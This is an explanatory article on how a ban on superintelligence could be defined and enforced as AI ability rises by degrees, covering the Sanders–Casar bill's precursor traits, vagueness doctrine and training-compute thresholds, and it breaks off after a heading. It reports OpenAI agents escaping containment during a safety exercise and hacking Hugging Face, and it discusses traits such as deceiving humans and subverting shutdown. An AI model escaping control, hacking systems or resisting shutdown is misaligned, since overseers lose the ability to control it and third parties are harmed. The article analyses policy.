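# Capability creep: enforcing a ban on superintelligence as general-purpose AI nears the line

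## What capability creep is and why a ban has to face it

Capability creep is the gradual approach of general-purpose AI systems to a prohibited level of ability through many small improvements. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do a wide range of tasks, including ones its developer did not aim for. Since 2025, campaigners and legislators, mainly in the United States and Britain, have proposed banning superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all cognitive work. Some proposals also cover less capable systems that have particular dangerous abilities. Every such law needs a prohibited line, the level of ability at which nobody may build, hold or use a system. Capability creep makes that line hard to police because ability rises by degrees and in many fields at once, so the release that crosses the line may not stand out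 from those before it.

Suppose a developer releases five systems in one year, each a little better than the last at coding, research and planning. Suppose also that the law forbids any system able to match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That phrase comes from *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of a US ban proposed by two members of Congress, Sanders and Casar. At the end of the year, a regulator scores all five systems on its own list of 100 cognitive tasks. The figures here are invented.

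| Release | What the developer changed | Tasks at a typical adult's level | Tasks at an expert's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Trained a new model | 58 | 21 |
| March | Gave the January model further training | 66 | 30 |
| June | Added a web browser and coding tools | 74 | 41 |
| September | Allowed more computing time per answer | 81 | 52 |
| December | Ran many copies as a team | 86 | 60 |

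Which release broke the law depends on how the law defines its terms. If "human performance" means a typical adult's and a "broad range" means more than half the list, the developer broke the law in January. If performance is measured against experts instead, the date moves to September. If the law requires an expert's level on three quarters of the tasks, all five releases are lawful. The bill that Congress received later that month covers systems that beat humans in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. That wording partly settles how many tasks count, but not which humans to compare against or whose list of tasks to use.

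It is harder to say who could have known at the time. The regulator had hindsight, but in January only the developer had the model, and its staff would have tested it as it then stood, with no browser and little time to work on each answer. The sponsors' summary also covers a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden abilities. From June onward, the developer added things around the March model without changing the model itself. If those additions count as easy modifications, and the standard is expert performance, the March release was unlawful from the day it came out, six months before any version of it had scored above half.

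### How a model gains ability after its first training

A general-purpose model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, which developers train in stages. In pretraining, a program runs the network on an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of text. This stage has traditionally used most of the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually written as a power of ten such as 10^26.

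Post-training turns the pretrained network into a useful assistant or agent. The developer trains it on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as programming problems, and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. A developer can repeat this process on the same pretrained model and sell each result under a new name. The gains can be large. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on an index of general ability grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the pace changing in April 2024. The speed-up roughly coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning and with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This timing suggests that much of the recent gain came from post-training, but doesn't prove it.

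A model's ability can also rise without further training. A model with a search engine, a place to run code and a file for notes can finish jobs that it could not do from memory. It also gets more hard questions right when it can write out more intermediate steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this extra computing during use among the sources of significant gains over the preceding year. Customers can often supply both the tools and the computing time, so a model may gain the last of the ability needed to reach a prohibited level on a computer that the developer never sees.

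*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, addresses part of this problem by setting a separate limit on the post-training of models that existed before the treaty took effect. Without that limit, a signatory could stop all new pretraining and still keep improving its existing models.

### Continuous, uneven and useful

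AI ability is nearly continuous. Epoch AI estimated that the average yearly gain among record-setting models is about the size of the step from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to its GPT-5, and a developer can deliver a gain of that size in one release or spread it over ten. A regulator also can't easily tell how far away the line is. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argued that AI has nothing like the Celsius scale, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. Test scores are related to ability, but a ten-point jump may reflect a small improvement or a huge one. If Lewis is right, a regulator could see from test scores that December's system is better than September's and still have no sound basis for calling it halfway to the line.

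AI capability is also uneven. Systems that are exceptional in some fields and poor in others are usually called *jagged*, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that AI may stay that way rather than become uniformly competent. It also points out that a system well short of general intelligence could pose serious risks in cybersecurity, biological research or persuasion. If a ban defines superintelligence as human-level performance nearly everywhere, it may not apply until long after a system has become dangerous in one field. A ban based on a list of dangerous abilities would apply sooner, but it would also cover systems that few people would call superintelligent. The leading developers' own safety policies take the second approach, attaching extra precautions to specific abilities.

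The same skill at finding software flaws helps engineers repair them and attackers exploit them. Knowledge of virology can also be used to help or to harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that several developers added safeguards to new models in the year before its publication because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. They still released the models, since the scientific ability that worried them was also much of what made the models useful.

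*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes three types of legal prohibition. A law can prohibit a particular use, whatever the system can do; an outcome, meaning a specified harm, whatever anyone intended; or a capability, however it is used. A ban on superintelligence is mainly a capability prohibition, so it rules out good uses along with bad ones. It also requires somebody to test systems in advance, whereas a ban on an outcome can rely on incident reports and liability afterwards.

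Older bans covered things that are easier to identify than superintelligence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) places AI "red lines" in the tradition of the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable instead of trying to manage them. Sarin, a nerve agent that the Chemical Weapons Convention lists by name, is a single molecule. One laboratory can test a sample for it, another can repeat the analysis, and the answer will be the same next year. Gradual improvements to a fertilizer do not turn it into sarin.

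Chemical weapons are somewhat harder to define than this comparison suggests. The convention also covers any toxic chemical that someone intends as a weapon, so chlorine is legal for treating water but not for filling shells, and inspectors have to consider purpose and quantity. General-purpose AI is closer to chlorine than to sarin. Unlike chlorine's toxicity, though, AI's capabilities grow from one quarter to the next. The definitions in AI are also looser: *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds that thresholds for intolerable AI risk are still largely qualitative.

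### Who wants a prohibition, and who does not

The modern campaign took shape on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Bloomberg reported the launch in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The one-sentence Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep control of the result, and the public strongly supports developing it. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. On the invented list of 100 tasks, that bar is far higher than a typical adult's level, and higher than an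 ordinary expert's.

The signatories were an unusual mix, partly by design. They included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI research, along with Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories soon after the launch and described the group as the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The institute also released a US poll in which 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Because the institute campaigns on the issue and few respondents will have thought about it for long, the poll is better evidence of unease than of support for any particular law.

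The signatories' reasons range from lost jobs and liberties to human extinction, and they share the premise that nobody yet knows how to control a system much more capable than its makers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense"; Hardin quotes him as asking only for adequate safety measures first. The Statement leaves open how anyone would recognize superintelligence as AI systems approach it. That is a minor fault in a petition, but legislators would have to settle the question.

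Lawmakers began trying to ban superintelligence in September 2026. On 8 September, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill in the UK Parliament to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister to back the bill and that the government had declined. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress. By then, supporters could point to an actual loss of control. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in search of answers to their assignment. Sanders cited the attack when he announced the bill, according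 to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quoted OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who endorsed the bill, but judged it unlikely to pass Congress.

Opponents make several independent arguments. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, argued that a ban would sacrifice medical and economic benefits that are already tangible to avoid risks that are still speculative, and that China would carry on regardless. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that President Trump also treats AI as a race. The sponsors answer the China argument by saying that the bill would oblige the government to seek international agreements. The strength of that answer depends on how likely such agreements are.

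Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) raises a different objection, that the US bill would outlaw systems already in use. The bill forbids listed "precursor" traits as well as superintelligence. One of these traits is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors' press release says today's models have. This would be a drafting error in a law aimed only at future systems, but it is less clearly one here because the sponsors also want to pause advanced development now. Still, a limit that existing systems have already passed calls for a different kind of enforcement from one they have yet to reach.

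A group between the two camps accepts the danger but doubts the remedy. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, argues in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that the US proposal goes too far. He opposes a permanent, unilateral ban but would consider a temporary pause and wants a dedicated AI agency. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for companies to slow the pace of improvement without halting training, with outside evaluators working inside each firm. The British government has moved some way in this direction since it turned down Sobel's bill. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) calls for international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, and promises new standards but no ban. Others favour stricter duties for more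 capable models. All of these approaches still require somebody to work out how capable a system is, so they face much of the same measurement problem as a ban.

### From a definition to an enforceable line

A ban on a level of ability works only if several things happen in order. First, legislators have to define the level in terms a tester could apply. In the example of the five releases, nobody disputed the scores, but the law could still be read three ways because it did not specify whose performance set the level or how many tasks it covered.

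A regulator would also like to know before training starts whether a planned model will cross the line, but that is impossible at present. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that "no one has the technical ability to confidently predict" what a new AI will be able to do. The treaty therefore uses computing power as a proxy, something easier to measure than dangerous ability that stands in for it in a rule. A proxy can give early warning, but this one becomes less reliable over time because better software lets developers reach the same ability with less training compute.

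Once a model exists, a capability evaluation can directly test what it can do. A threshold is the level, fixed beforehand, at which the result has consequences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one of Anthropic's thresholds, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. That is more concrete than "a broad range", though the reviewers gave the company only 25% for quantifying its thresholds. The result also depends on elicitation, which is testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability with prompts, tools, computing time or further training. With little elicitation, the January model in the example looks safer than it is.

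Proxies and tests are inexact, so a rule that takes effect only when a model reaches the line will often come too late. One response is to group models or developers into tiers, each with its own duties. A trigger, such as a test result or an amount of training compute, moves a model into a tier with heavier duties. Reporting might begin at one level, outside testing at the next, and a halt to further training just below the prohibition. The safety margin is the gap between the level at which a developer must act and the level that is dangerous. It has to be wide enough to cover errors in the tests, plus whatever ability a model can gain from new tools after passing them.

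Enforcement is the last step and depends on all the earlier ones. An inspector needs access to the model and the authority to stop a training run or order a product withdrawn. The inspector also has to act before the developer publishes the model's weights. If a test shows only after publication that the model is over the line, the developer can be ordered to withdraw it, but the order won't affect copies that other people already have.

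## Defining the prohibited system in law

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) would permanently ban superintelligence under US criminal law, along with any system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits. It would also pause work on "advanced" systems, which it identifies by training compute, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, Stan reports, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Unlike the numerical compute limit, the two bans are defined by descriptions of ability, which a prosecutor, a judge or a company's lawyer would have to interpret for a particular model.

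### Two tests for superintelligence

According to Stan's account of the introduced text, the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or is skilled enough to destroy or disempower humanity through a plan it devises itself.

The summary that Sanders and Casar had released three weeks earlier, on 3 September, set a lower bar for the first test, requiring only abilities that "match or exceed" human ones across a "broad range" of domains or tasks. Thirty fields out of two hundred might count as a broad range, whereas "most" in the introduced text means more than half. Dropping "match" matters more, because matching people across the board is the usual informal meaning of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and some developers think they have already reached it. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day the summary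 came out, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as AGI. Under the summary's wording, a prosecutor could have presented that remark to a jury as close to a confession. It would prove much less under the introduced wording, which requires a system to exceed people. Executives also have commercial reasons to make such claims.

The phrase "domains or tasks" leaves unclear which unit to count, and the "or" seems to let the prosecution choose. A model will meet the definition much sooner if the unit is a task, such as summarizing a judgment or checking a dose, because models do best at short, well-specified work. If the unit is a domain, such as law or medicine, the model has to outdo people at something like a whole profession.

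According to the sponsors' summary, the first test also covers a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden abilities. Without a clause like this, a developer could stay within the law by training a model to refuse certain requests, or by selling it without the tools that make it dangerous. The clause doesn't specify who would do the modifying, or with how much skill and money. US firearms law has faced the same difficulty. It treats a weapon as a machine gun if someone can "readily" restore it to automatic fire, and in 1973 a federal appeals court held that a gun needing about eight hours of work in a properly equipped machine shop met that standard. Courts could develop a similar measure for AI, perhaps in engineer-hours or dollars of computing.

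If the law banned models that could easily be given prohibited abilities, a model could become illegal without being changed. Getting more ability out of a fixed set of weights becomes easier as engineers write better tools and computing gets cheaper. A disabled machine gun, by contrast, takes about as long to restore this year as it did last year.

The second test has a different weakness, which is that it can't be run directly. Testers can't ask a model to disempower humanity and record the result, so they would have to measure component skills such as hacking, persuasion and long-range planning, then judge whether together they are "sufficient". Sanders and Casar's summary gives "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example of disempowerment. Overthrowing a government is difficult, but undermining one might take only a competent disinformation campaign, which would make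 this test easier to fail than the first.

### The precursor traits and the acts forbidden

A ban on superintelligence alone would apply late, perhaps too late to enforce, so the bill also includes a rule on precursors. Del Schlangen, quoting the introduced text in Reason, reports that it defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything about a system that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six traits. These include the "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the ability to circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call names three more: the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office listed that ability on 3 September, in *Sanders, Casar to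 Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, among the dangerous abilities the ban would cover.

The definition's reach depends on whether its six traits are a complete list or only examples. If the list is complete, the general phrase "could lead to" only explains why Congress chose those traits. If they are examples, a prosecutor could argue for a seventh, such as a very long memory or skill at recruiting human helpers, and a developer would not learn that the trait was illegal until charged with building it.

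Under the bill, no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with one of the traits. "Possess" covers anyone who has downloaded a model's weights, including a university or hobbyist that did not help make it. "Fund" covers investors and perhaps charitable donors, and a lawyer could argue that it covers a customer paying a monthly subscription. The bill also applies "deploy" to internal use. Otherwise, a company could keep its strongest model off the market and use it to help develop the next one.

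The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. US criminal law generally calls people reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and go ahead anyway. Suppose a laboratory's staff estimate a one-in-five chance that their next model will be able to automate AI research, and they start the training run even though they don't want that result. They would probably be safe if the law required intent, but under a recklessness standard they could be prosecuted, and their own forecast would be the main evidence against them. This gives companies a reason to forecast carefully and heed the result, but also a reason not to write forecasts down, because a person has to be aware of a risk to be reckless about it. Congress could remove the second incentive by punishing negligence, but that would mean imprisoning engineers for honest mistakes.

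Cappelletti reports that individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years in some cases. In their summary, Sanders and Casar compared this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also proposed the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or taking away its right to do business. The summary applies both penalties to attempts to get round the bans.

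### A current model under the six traits

Any one of the six traits is enough to make a system illegal, so the result for any model depends on the most loosely defined trait. The table gives a broad and a narrow reading of each, both of which a lawyer could credibly defend.

| Trait | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Automates or greatly accelerates AI research | Performs some steps unaided, such as writing and running an experiment | Takes a project from idea to finished model with no human help |
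| Circumvents restrictions to hack into computers | Has done so at least once, in a test or by accident | Does so reliably against well-defended targets |
| Uplifts weapons design | Helps a novice more than a search engine would | Supplies a step that trained specialists lack |
| Deceives humans | Can write a convincing lie on request | Misleads its operators without any instruction to do so |
| Modifies its own functions | Can rewrite its own prompts, notes or tools | Can change its own weights |
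| Subverts shutdown commands | Has evaded one in a laboratory test | Keeps running when its operators seriously try to stop it |

Under the broad readings, a leading model of late 2026, such as Astra, has at least four of the traits. It can run experiments, write a plausible lie and, when it works as a programming agent, edit the files that govern its own behaviour. OpenAI's agents had already shown in the Hugging Face attack that they can hack. The evidence on weapons is less clear, because developers have mostly said only that they can't rule the ability out. Under the narrow readings, the same model may have none of the traits, or only the hacking one.

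The ban's scope depends most on the word "automate". Programs have automated parts of AI research for about a decade, for example by searching through thousands of possible network layouts for the best one. If automating any part of the process is enough, the ban covers software that nobody considers dangerous. If a system has to automate the whole process, the ban applies only once a company no longer needs its researchers, which is roughly the moment the sponsors want to prevent. A sensible line lies somewhere between the two, perhaps where a system does most of a research team's work, but the word "automate" doesn't specify where.

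"Greatly accelerate" can at least be tied to a measurement. Reason connects it to an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. People can reasonably disagree about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" and about which baseline to use. Doubling the pace of researchers who have no AI is much easier than doubling the pace of researchers who already have last year's AI.

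Deception may be an even wider category than automation. Chatbots could already write persuasive phishing emails in 2023. Unless the full clause limits the trait to deception that nobody asked for, it covers almost every language model on the market, including small ones that run on a phone.

### Does the bill outlaw today's systems?

Schlangen's main objection in Reason is that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The objection rests on the sponsors' own press release, in which they wrote that today's models can get past restrictions to hack into computers and can automate AI research. The bill lists both traits and forbids anyone to possess a system with either one. Schlangen adds that the bill punishes developers for what a system could do, even if it has harmed no one, and that it uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it.

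A press release is weak evidence of what a statute means, because judges start from the text and politicians describing a danger to reporters don't choose their words as a drafter would. It is better evidence of what the sponsors want, and they do want to stop advanced development for a time. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke enthusiastically about medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. The objection also exposes a conflict between the bill's permanent ban and its charters. The pause on advanced AI is temporary, and the charters that follow it make sense only if companies can then lawfully build advanced systems. If every leading model has a precursor trait, the permanent ban already covers them all, and the department will have few advanced systems to charter. Courts try to avoid readings that leave other parts of a law without effect, so a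 judge would have good reason to prefer the narrow column of the table.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation objects to prohibition itself, arguing that a ban gives up real benefits to avoid speculative harms. The strength of that objection depends on how the law defines the banned systems. A ban limited to systems far beyond today's would give up benefits that are also speculative, while a ban covering models that hospitals and engineers already use would cause immediate losses that are easy to count. The objection is therefore strongest if Schlangen has read the bill correctly.

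A precursor rule is meant to apply early, and the sponsors have some evidence that waiting is unsafe. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders pointed out that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had escaped. If a company needs two weeks to notice that systems short of superintelligence have escaped, a law that begins to apply at superintelligence leaves no time to act. In the same announcement, the office recalled the companies' own promises. Meta had said that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their safeguards failed to keep up with their systems. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause scaling or delay new models in that case. The sponsors say their bill holds the companies to those promises. Casar complained in Roll Call that no other industry gets to set safety limits by its own tolerance for risk.

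Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition with a few hundred signatures, relays a related argument from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He argues that laws routinely regulate categories whose edges need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. Both points are sound and support drawing the line early, but the bill may draw it so early that systems used by millions of people have already crossed it.

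Drug law has dealt with precursors for decades. Ephedrine, for example, is a decongestant and also a raw material for methamphetamine. US law makes firms that handle such listed chemicals register and keep records. Possessing one becomes a serious crime, with a maximum of 20 years for the most sensitive chemicals, only when the holder intends to make an illegal drug, or knows or has reasonable cause to believe that somebody will. The superintelligence bill instead attaches its penalty to the precursor itself. A defender could answer that ephedrine cannot turn itself into methamphetamine, whereas a system that automates AI research might take the next step toward superintelligence before its owner had decided anything. That answer works well for research automation and self-modification, but badly for deception and help with weapons, which are dangerous in their own right without obviously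 being steps toward superintelligence.

### The narrower bill on self-improvement

Casar has begun to argue for a narrower law. In early November 2026 he posted "Ban RSI". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which in turn does the same. A few days later, according to Reason, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority in the new Congress and might even win Republican votes. Pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce their ideas anyway.

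Confining the ban to self-improvement would remove the traits that fit least well, including deception, but keep the one in Schlangen's first example. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which uses the phrase "automate or greatly accelerate" instead of defining recursive self-improvement. If the skinny bill copies that clause, it will be shorter than the Act but no clearer about today's models.

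Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has planned a similar bill. His Human Control Over AI Act would ban AI that improves itself until federal safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for violations, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes the ban as temporary and part of a comprehensive package for the industry. A temporary ban can tolerate a looser definition because a harmless system banned by mistake would only be delayed, whereas a permanent ban with the same wording would keep it off the market until Congress changed the law.

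Drafters could also address self-improvement by forbidding an activity, an option that the other traits mostly don't offer. For example, the law could prohibit letting AI agents design and launch the training of a successor without a person approving each run. A company could then tell whether it was breaking the law by checking its own procedures, without measuring its model's capabilities. The weakness is that an engineer could comply with the rule while exercising very little control, for instance by approving forty runs a day on the advice of the AI that designed them.

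### Other ways to draw the line

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, S. 2938, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines superintelligence but bans nothing based on that definition. A system must have, or be easy to modify to have, all three of these characteristics: it can work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended settings, it can match or exceed people across most domains or tasks, and it might be able to change its own functions in ways that escape human control. The newer Sanders and Casar bill is clearly similar, but it makes self-modification illegal by itself, while S. 2938 counts it only in combination with the other two characteristics.

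The duties in S. 2938 depend on training compute, which is easier to identify than superintelligence. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* explains that the bill covers systems above a compute threshold and would have the Department of Energy set up a programme within 90 days to test them for dangerous behaviour. Developers would have to give the testers what they need, including data, weights and architecture, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a supportive reading by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and the text reproduced on congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1,000,000 a day for violations. The offence is failing to disclose, which a court can establish from correspondence. The bill defines superintelligence to guide the evaluators, so loose wording in that definition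 does not expose anyone to prison.

A Senate committee has had the bill since September 2025. Its central idea also appears in an outline that Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office published that December. The outline includes an Energy Department programme with the same name, to collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control.

Alex Sobel's bill in the British Parliament is closer to the US ban. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, it was drafted by ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI. The bill aims to prevent the development of such systems in the UK and beyond. It is a private member's bill, so the government did not introduce it and it competes for very little parliamentary time. Such bills rarely become law, and this one is even less likely to because the government has refused to back it.

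The British government has since preferred to say that humans must always keep control of AI. This is a different kind of test rather than a milder version of the same line, because control depends on the laboratory as well as the model. The same weights could be lawful in a company with good monitoring and unlawful in a careless one. A test of control would allow capable systems that people can reliably manage, but it would also give every developer an incentive to claim that its own systems qualify.

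The European Union took another route in Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. As adopted, the article prohibits eight practices, and a system's abilities alone do not violate any of the prohibitions. The practices include scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, and inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. A general-purpose model may well be able to guess a person's mood from a video. Its developer does not break the emotion rule by building it, but an employer who uses it to identify bad-tempered staff does, and can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

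Capability creep therefore barely affects the European list. Social scoring is the same practice now as it was in 2024, no matter how much the models have improved, and an investigator can prove it from contracts and logs. But the approach works only when a person or company misuses the system and can still be fined afterwards. The sponsors of the superintelligence bans fear a system that causes harm without anyone choosing to misuse it, and a list of forbidden uses offers no protection against that danger. A ban on abilities covers it, but brings all the measurement problems that the Europeans avoided.

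### Broad standards, exact rules and the vagueness doctrine

Each of these drafts involves a choice about how precise the definition should be. A speed limit is an exact rule that drivers can check against a speedometer. "Drive with reasonable care" is a broad standard, and its meaning in a given case becomes certain only when a court decides. Exact rules are easy to follow, but they are also easy to evade and go out of date. If Congress banned any model that scored above 90% on a named test, developers could train models to stay below that score, and harmless models would pass 90% within a year or two. A standard such as "greatly accelerate" still applies as the technology changes, but a cautious company may stop well short of what Congress meant to forbid, while a less cautious one goes further and hopes a jury will side with it.

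American drug law faced this problem with designer drugs in the 1980s, when chemists evaded the list of banned substances by changing a molecule slightly and selling the result before regulators could add it. Congress responded by letting the attorney general add new drugs to the list temporarily through a faster procedure, a power the Supreme Court upheld in 1991 in *Touby v. United States*. Congress also passed a broad standard that treats a drug meant for human consumption as illegal if its structure and effects are "substantially similar" to those of a drug on the list. Most courts have upheld that standard. A Department of Artificial Intelligence could use the same combination, with a general prohibition in the statute and a published list of tests that officials can update in weeks. This would be harder for AI than for drugs, because chemists can at least agree on what molecule they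 are comparing.

A criminal standard also has to satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which courts derive from that guarantee, a criminal law is invalid if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so open-ended that police and prosecutors can enforce it as they please. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court explained that a law is vague when it is unclear what fact the prosecution has to prove, not when that fact is hard to prove. Most of the listed traits therefore have a fair chance of surviving a vagueness challenge. Whether a model can hack into a computer may be hard to establish, but it is a recognizable fact. Judges also regularly apply words like "greatly" and "substantial."

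The phrase "could lead to" is more open to a vagueness challenge. The closest precedent is *Johnson v. United States* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes posing "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime, estimate its risk and then decide whether that risk was high enough, and the Court held that the two uncertainties together made the provision unconstitutionally vague. The precursor definition combines similar uncertainties and lacks even the sentencing law's requirement that the risk be serious. A court would have to imagine how AI might develop from a given trait, with no stated likelihood or time period, and then decide whether the imagined result met a contested definition of superintelligence. Read literally, the phrase could cover a good memory or a large budget for chips.

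The government would have several replies. The Court said in *Johnson* that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws applying a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct, and a prosecution under this bill would concern a real model. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in rules for businesses, which can consult lawyers and ask the regulator for guidance, though they tolerate less when the penalty is prison. Requiring proof of a guilty state of mind can also save a vague law, because it spares people who had no idea they were near the line. The recklessness requirement therefore helps the government with the listed traits, but much less with an unlisted one, because a developer can hardly disregard the risk of crossing a line that nobody has described.

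A judge who wanted to save the provision could treat the six traits as a complete list. The Supreme Court similarly confined a vague fraud law to bribes and kickbacks in *Skilling v. United States* (2010). Congress could get the same result more reliably by writing "means" before the list, either deleting "could lead to" or specifying how likely the outcome must be, and stating how much of the research process a system must automate. It could also let a developer submit a model to the department and rely on the answer. The answer would need to expire, perhaps after six months, because new tools may bring a lawful model under the ban.

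## Training compute as an early trigger

A regulator can't test every model, so it needs an easy way to decide which ones to examine closely. Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a threshold of 10^26, as does SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models.

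One advantage of a compute trigger is that it can apply before a model exists. A developer has to reserve chips and electricity months ahead, so it knows in advance roughly how many operations a training run will take. A law can therefore require advance notice, which no test of ability can provide. Large runs are also hard to hide, since they need thousands of scarce chips in buildings with their own power supply. Biden's order, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office, also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full capacity.

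The last reason is that compute tracked ability. In the years before these rules, researchers had found that a model's prediction error falls predictably as its developer adds compute and data, a pattern known as "scaling laws". Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that this let regulators forecast roughly what kind of advance a planned run would bring. Only a few rich companies could afford the largest runs, so the rules also did not affect small firms or ordinary users.

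### Counting the operations

The usual estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. It uses about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

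Meta published the figures for the largest version of Llama 3.1, a model it released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Meta's own total was the same. The model is almost four times over the European figure and well under half of the American one.

An inspector can check such a total against the hardware. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16,000 chips need about 69 days for this run. Delivery records and electricity bills should be consistent with those figures. If a developer declared only a tenth of the true total, that would account for about 7 days, and the developer would have to explain how it used the chips for the other two months.

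Without the developer's records, the estimate is much rougher. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord puts GPT-4 at about 10^12 parameters and 10^13 training tokens, which gives 6 × 10^25 operations. But many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only part of the network for each token, so only the active parameters count. If a quarter of GPT-4's parameters were active at a time, the total would drop to 1.5 × 10^25. Estimates from hardware are also uncertain, because chips work faster with less precise numbers and companies seldom publish which precision they used.

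### How a fixed number drifts

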